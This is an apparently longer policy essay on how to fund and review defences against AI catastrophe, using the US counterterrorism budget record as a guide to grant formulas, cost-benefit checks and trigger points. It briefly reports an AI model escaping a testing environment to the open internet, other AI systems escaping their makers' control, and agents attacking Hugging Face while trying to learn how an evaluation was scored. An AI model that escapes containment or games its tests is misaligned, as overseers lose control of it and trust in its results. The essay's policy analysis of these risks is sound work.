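Many defences against AI catastrophe protect everyone equally, wherever the work is done. If testers find a dangerous ability in a model and its developer fixes it, people in Wyoming benefit as much as people in California. The same is true of alignment research, checks on DNA orders and vaccine design. Dividing this money among states would waste it. Under the 2001 formula, the $84 million that the Institute for Progress proposed for a testing centre would guarantee each small state $630,000, less than the cost of two technical experts. California would get enough for about 18. No state could test an advanced model properly, and dozens would duplicate each other's attempts. This money should go wherever the skilled people and the computing power are.

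Defences that limit damage, such as hospitals, water systems, power companies and public health laboratories, usually serve particular places. The best way to divide money among them depends on the threat.

An engineered virus would spread through travel, so it makes sense to concentrate monitoring at large airports and cities. Hospital beds, protective equipment and vaccine doses should roughly follow population. The case for giving every state a minimum is strongest for laboratories, because an outbreak that one state fails to identify will soon reach the others. A grant that helps Wyoming identify a new pathogen quickly also protects Californians, unlike one that buys chemical suits for Wyoming's firefighters.

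Distance gives little protection against a cyberattack. A bomber has to travel to a target and will probably choose a prominent one, but an AI agent can probe thousands of water systems in an afternoon and break into any that still use a default password. A small town without a computer specialist may therefore be more likely to suffer a break-in than New York, though fewer people would lose their water. Officials can still estimate each place's risk by multiplying probability by damage, but population and past attacks will predict the probability less well than they did for terrorism.

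### State cybersecurity grants

The closest existing model is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in the infrastructure law of 2021 with $1 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Its formula is more generous to small states than the one the 9/11 Commission criticised. The 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico get 1 percent each, the four smaller territories get 0.25 percent each and tribal governments get 3 percent in total. These shares take up 56 percent of the money, and the law divides half of the rest by population and half by rural population.

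Over the whole $1 billion, this comes to roughly $19 per person in Wyoming and a little over $1 in California. That gap is more than twice as wide as under the PATRIOT Act formula. The calculation does not depend on which computer systems are most exposed or what would happen if they failed.

Congress tried to make up for this with rules that apply after the money reaches the states. Each state has to write a cybersecurity plan, pass at least 80 percent of its grant to local governments and spend at least a quarter of it in rural areas. States also had to contribute a share of the cost, which rose from 10 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the fourth. Sharing the cost gives a state some reason to turn down projects it does not value, and the homeland security grants mostly lacked this requirement. It may also deter the poorest towns, which are least able to protect themselves.

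Congress's original funding ended with fiscal year 2025, though states have several years to spend each grant. In November 2025 the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme until 2033 and extend it to cover AI systems. Like the House bill on the testing centre, it would not itself provide money.

Federal AI money can also come with conditions unrelated to defence. In 2025 a Senate budget bill offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they suspended most of their own AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. An official who counted such a grant as safety spending would have to subtract the effect of any safety law a state suspended to get it.

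Even well-designed grants may be the wrong tool for the smallest places. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and $100 million divided equally among them would give each $2,000, too little to hire anyone. The same sum could fund a national service that scans every system for known weaknesses, tells operators how to fix them and sends engineers to help those who cannot fix them alone. The federal cyber-defence agency already offers free scanning to utilities that ask for it. A national service would reach Wyoming's towns without a formula for dividing the money, and its engineers could go first to the systems where a failure would harm the most people.

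## Checking whether the spending works

Once the money has gone to laboratories, states and testers, officials have to find out whether it is reducing the danger. A programme against rare disasters can fail for decades without anyone noticing, and after 2001 few people in the United States had a political reason to check whether counterterrorism spending worked.

### Why events seldom correct the budget

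Mueller and Stewart explain why counterterrorism budgets rarely shrink by citing the journalist James Fallows, who wrote in 2010 that "the political incentives here work only one way". A politician who backs more spending can say that the measures worked if no attack follows, and that the country must go further if one does. A politician who wants to spend less can never prove they were right, and will take the blame for any later attack.

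Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1 percent chance of a major attack each year. A new programme either halves that chance or does nothing, and officials think these are equally likely. After ten quiet years, they should raise the probability that it works only from 50 to 51 percent, because a quiet decade was likely either way. An attack in any one year is stronger evidence and should lower the probability from 50 to 33 percent. The politicians Fallows describes would treat the same attack as a reason to expand the programme.

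Suppose abolishing a programme raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 1.1 percent. If an attack follows, there is a 10 in 11 chance that it would have happened anyway, but the politician who cut the programme would have a hard time explaining that to the public.

### People who depend on the threat

Sheehan noted that officials who exaggerated the threat seldom faced consequences. The defence analyst Benjamin Friedman saw a related habit in think tanks, where it is easier to write about how to control a danger than to ask how large it is. Few analysts volunteer work that would hurt their funders.

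*The Dangers of Alarmism* (Mueller, 2015) describes the Threat Matrix, a daily list of leads that American agencies thought they had to follow up, which was included in the president's morning briefing. No official wanted to remove a lead that might turn out to be the next attack. One entry recorded a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States unless it paid. The source was an email that demanded a 42-digit number of dollars and ended with a cartoon villain's laugh. The FBI traced the sender, and the Philippine police visited the sender's parents.

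The journalists Dana Priest and William Arkin counted about 1,074 federal organisations and almost 2,000 companies that worked on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence by 2009. The government had created or reorganised at least 263 of the organisations since 2001. Mueller calculates that this was more than two for every person the government had caught plotting an attack in the country.

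*Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (Mueller, 2023) puts more of the responsibility on voters. The day before the September 11 attacks, no poll respondents named terrorism as the country's most important problem, and the day after, 46 percent did. About 40 percent of Americans were still worried at the end of 2001 that terrorists might harm them or their family, and about as many were in 2021, although officials had largely stopped predicting imminent attacks. If Mueller is right, calmer statements from officials would not have been enough to reassure the public.

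But the polls don't show that public fear required this much spending. Mueller and Stewart point out that voters wanted the government to do something, but did not ask for particular measures such as making passengers take off their shoes. Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on homeland security in proportion to their size, and their politicians have not obviously suffered for it.

### What reviewers found

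By 2006 the Department of Homeland Security was the government's largest non-military bureaucracy, and one of its senior economists admitted that the department did not know "a whole lot" about the overall costs and benefits of its work. The following year the Congressional Research Service concluded that the department could not say how much it was reducing risk for the money it spent.

Congress then asked the National Research Council to examine the department's risk analysis. The council's committee spent nearly two years on this and reported in 2010. It thought well of the department's models of natural disasters but advised readers to place "only low confidence" in most of the department's other analyses. In several cases the committee could not tell what problem an analysis addressed, and it sometimes had to guess how a model worked because nobody had written it down. Floods have a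 much longer record than terrorist attacks, which explains some of the difference in quality but not the missing documentation. Mueller found no sign that any news organisation covered the report.

The same year, the department began installing full-body scanners at airports, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. GAO had called a cost-benefit study important, but Mueller and Stewart could find none. By a rough calculation, if a successful airliner bombing costs $25 billion, the scanners have to prevent one about every 21 years to justify their cost. In Stewart and Mueller's later model of passenger-borne bombs, all checkpoint screening together prevents one about every 190 years. The department might have had good reasons to reject these figures, which it could have explained in a study.

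GAO also asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that a study would help "frame the discussion" but said it would burden the agency's resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could do it in a year or less. Five analysts at $350,000 each would have cost $1.75 million. Federal homeland security spending was about $75 billion a year at the time.

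### Harm from security itself

A review also has to count the harm a defence does, such as the estimated 500 or more extra road deaths a year among travellers avoiding airport delays. Stewart and Mueller assumed that, without new security, attacks like those of 2001 would kill an average of 300 people a year. If both figures were right, airport security would have caused more road deaths than it could prevent by stopping such attacks, even if it stopped every one. But the road figure comes from a single study, and it is hard to separate travellers who gave up flying because of security from those who did so because of fares.

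Other harm is harder to put a number on. The FBI moved agents from investigating organised crime and embezzlement to counterterrorism, and Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that their trillion-dollar tally of costs leaves out the crimes this allowed.

Defences against AI can cause harm too. The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, a type of test meant to make AI safer. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). A testing budget should therefore include money for containment, and a review of that budget should count escapes as harm.

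### Later improvements

The department did become more careful in some areas. As the previous section described, FEMA improved its grant scores and accepted GAO's criticisms of them. In 2014 the department cancelled a new generation of BioWatch sensors, which sample city air for dangerous germs, after GAO questioned whether the department had justified them. Successive secretaries also postponed the legal deadline for scanning every container.

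In the BioWatch and container cases, the department declined to buy something new. Cutting a programme that already has staff and suppliers is harder. Stewart and Mueller first published their figures on air marshals in 2008, and Mueller was still arguing for a cut in 2023.

### Whether AI has the opposite bias

After 2001, people took a quiet year as proof that counterterrorism defences were working. Because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, people can conclude from a quiet year that nobody needs defences against it. Asteroid defence, which has a small budget, has the same problem. Mueller accepts that governments sometimes underestimate threats, as they did with Hitler's Germany, and suspects that the exaggeration of threats after 1945 was partly an overcorrection.

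Strict rules on AI would cost some of America's richest companies a great deal, whereas no American industry lost business when the government pursued al-Qaeda. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund to oppose rules they considered too strict. It had more than $100 million, enough to cover the American testing centre's appropriation for ten years.

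Companies object to rules more than to grants, though. ABC News reports that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer has little to fear from a well-funded tester that cannot delay a release, and a good test result may help sell its product. Industry lobbying could therefore give the centre a larger budget but weaker powers, and an official should look at both before calling the result an improvement.

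After a first disaster, the bias would probably switch to the one Fallows described. Federal homeland security spending rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. There are small signs of a similar reaction to AI. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. By early November he had formally established a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks, but the testing centre's funding was still $10 million.

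The public's reaction may depend on whom it blames. After an American bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, over 40 percent of Americans worried about becoming victims of terrorism, but the share fell considerably over the next few years. After the attacks of 2001, it stayed high. Mueller thinks fear lasts longer when the enemy has foreign connections. If so, a disaster caused by a Chinese model might drive American spending for decades, while one caused by a Californian company might not. But the 2001 attacks also killed many times as many people as the Oklahoma City bombing, which could explain the difference by itself.

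### The independence of the American testing centre

An agency that tests AI models could supply the evidence that homeland security's reviewers lacked, if it can report what it finds. In 2026 the American centre lost some of its ability to report its findings. Its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, held the post for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

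In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). An executive order of 2 June had just told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd 2026). Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked it to study.

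The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 (released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai), an item on a second Z.ai model from August, a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the British institute, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. All three models are Chinese, so Americans can learn something from the centre about their rivals' models but very little about the ones most of them use.

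Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. After a lawsuit, the administration agreed to give a nonprofit documents about the framework, then withheld key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

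None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the White House wants to keep American AI ahead of China's, so it has a reason to dislike a finding that would delay an American model.

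Secrecy is justified for the methods, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power station would help attackers. That doesn't justify hiding how many models the centre tested, how many crossed a danger threshold, or whether any developer delayed a release as a result. American regulators already publish data from car crash tests.

### Safeguards

A budget office can correct for these biases in advance, and the counterterrorism record contains some evidence about each way of doing it.

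Checking whether the spending works can start with requiring every programme to state how much risk it expects to remove. Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents and found only one such published estimate, so for almost every other programme, no result could have shown that it had failed. NASA's asteroid search had a clear target, so anyone could see that NASA missed it in 2020.

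The target should measure a step on the way to a disaster, because disasters themselves are too rare to measure. In airport security, undercover testers could measure such a step in weeks. According to results leaked in 2015, they got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Testers of AI defences could similarly order dangerous DNA sequences and count how many suppliers fill the order. Targets are easier to cheat when an AI system is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so testers need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

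Publishing evaluations costs little, but it does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. The National Research Council published its criticisms in 2010, but they had no visible effect on the news, and its committee heard of no efforts to fix the problems. Publication can still help people who have no interest in budgets. According to Budd's letter, the centre's research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

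Independent auditors had little effect when the department could ignore them, as it did over the scanners. Congress could have withheld part of the scanner money until the study appeared. Auditors of AI defences also have little independent evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Sharing an auditor also makes sense for small programmes. One percent of Britain's £415 million for defence would pay for a serious evaluation, but 1 percent of the American centre's appropriation is $100,000, less than a third of the cost of one technical expert.

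Expiry dates have a poor record in counterterrorism. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an end date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It set up temporary terrorism insurance support in 2002 and renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The House bill's authorisation for the testing centre would end after fiscal year 2032, but Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation lapses, so that date may not force a decision. Ending the funding itself does force a decision, but this is dangerous before a first disaster, when legislators may let a useful programme lapse because nothing has happened. Short expiry dates suit money that a legislature votes for in the months after a scare, while research that takes ten years to produce results needs longer ones.

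Governments have hardly tried trigger points, which commit them in advance to raising or cutting funds when they see certain evidence. The closest example in homeland security was the colour-coded alert scale introduced in 2002. It had five levels but no published criteria for moving between them, and in nine years it never dropped to either of the two lowest. The system that replaced it in 2011 issued alerts with end dates. The table suggests triggers for AI defences, with illustrative thresholds that an official would need to settle with experts.

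| Evidence | Raise funding if | Cut or redirect funding if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials of novices in a laboratory | AI users complete the main tasks five times as often as others | Two new generations of models make no difference |
| Undercover orders for dangerous DNA | Suppliers fill more than 10 percent of them | Suppliers fill under 1 percent for three years |
| Government tests of models | Testers find dangers that developers missed | No finding affects a release in two years |
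| Real incidents | An AI system causes 50 deaths or $100 million in damage | Serious escapes stop while models keep improving |

A trigger should also limit how much a government spends in a panic. After a serious incident, the finance ministry could release a reserve of fixed size for the step that failed and delay any permanent increase until investigators had reported. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the 2001 attacks, long before the 9/11 Commission explained what went wrong.

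Two missed years in the third row may mean that developers are ignoring the testers, not that the testers are useless. In that case, the centre needs legal powers more than money. Outsiders cannot yet apply that row to the American centre, because the government does not publish the effects of its tests.
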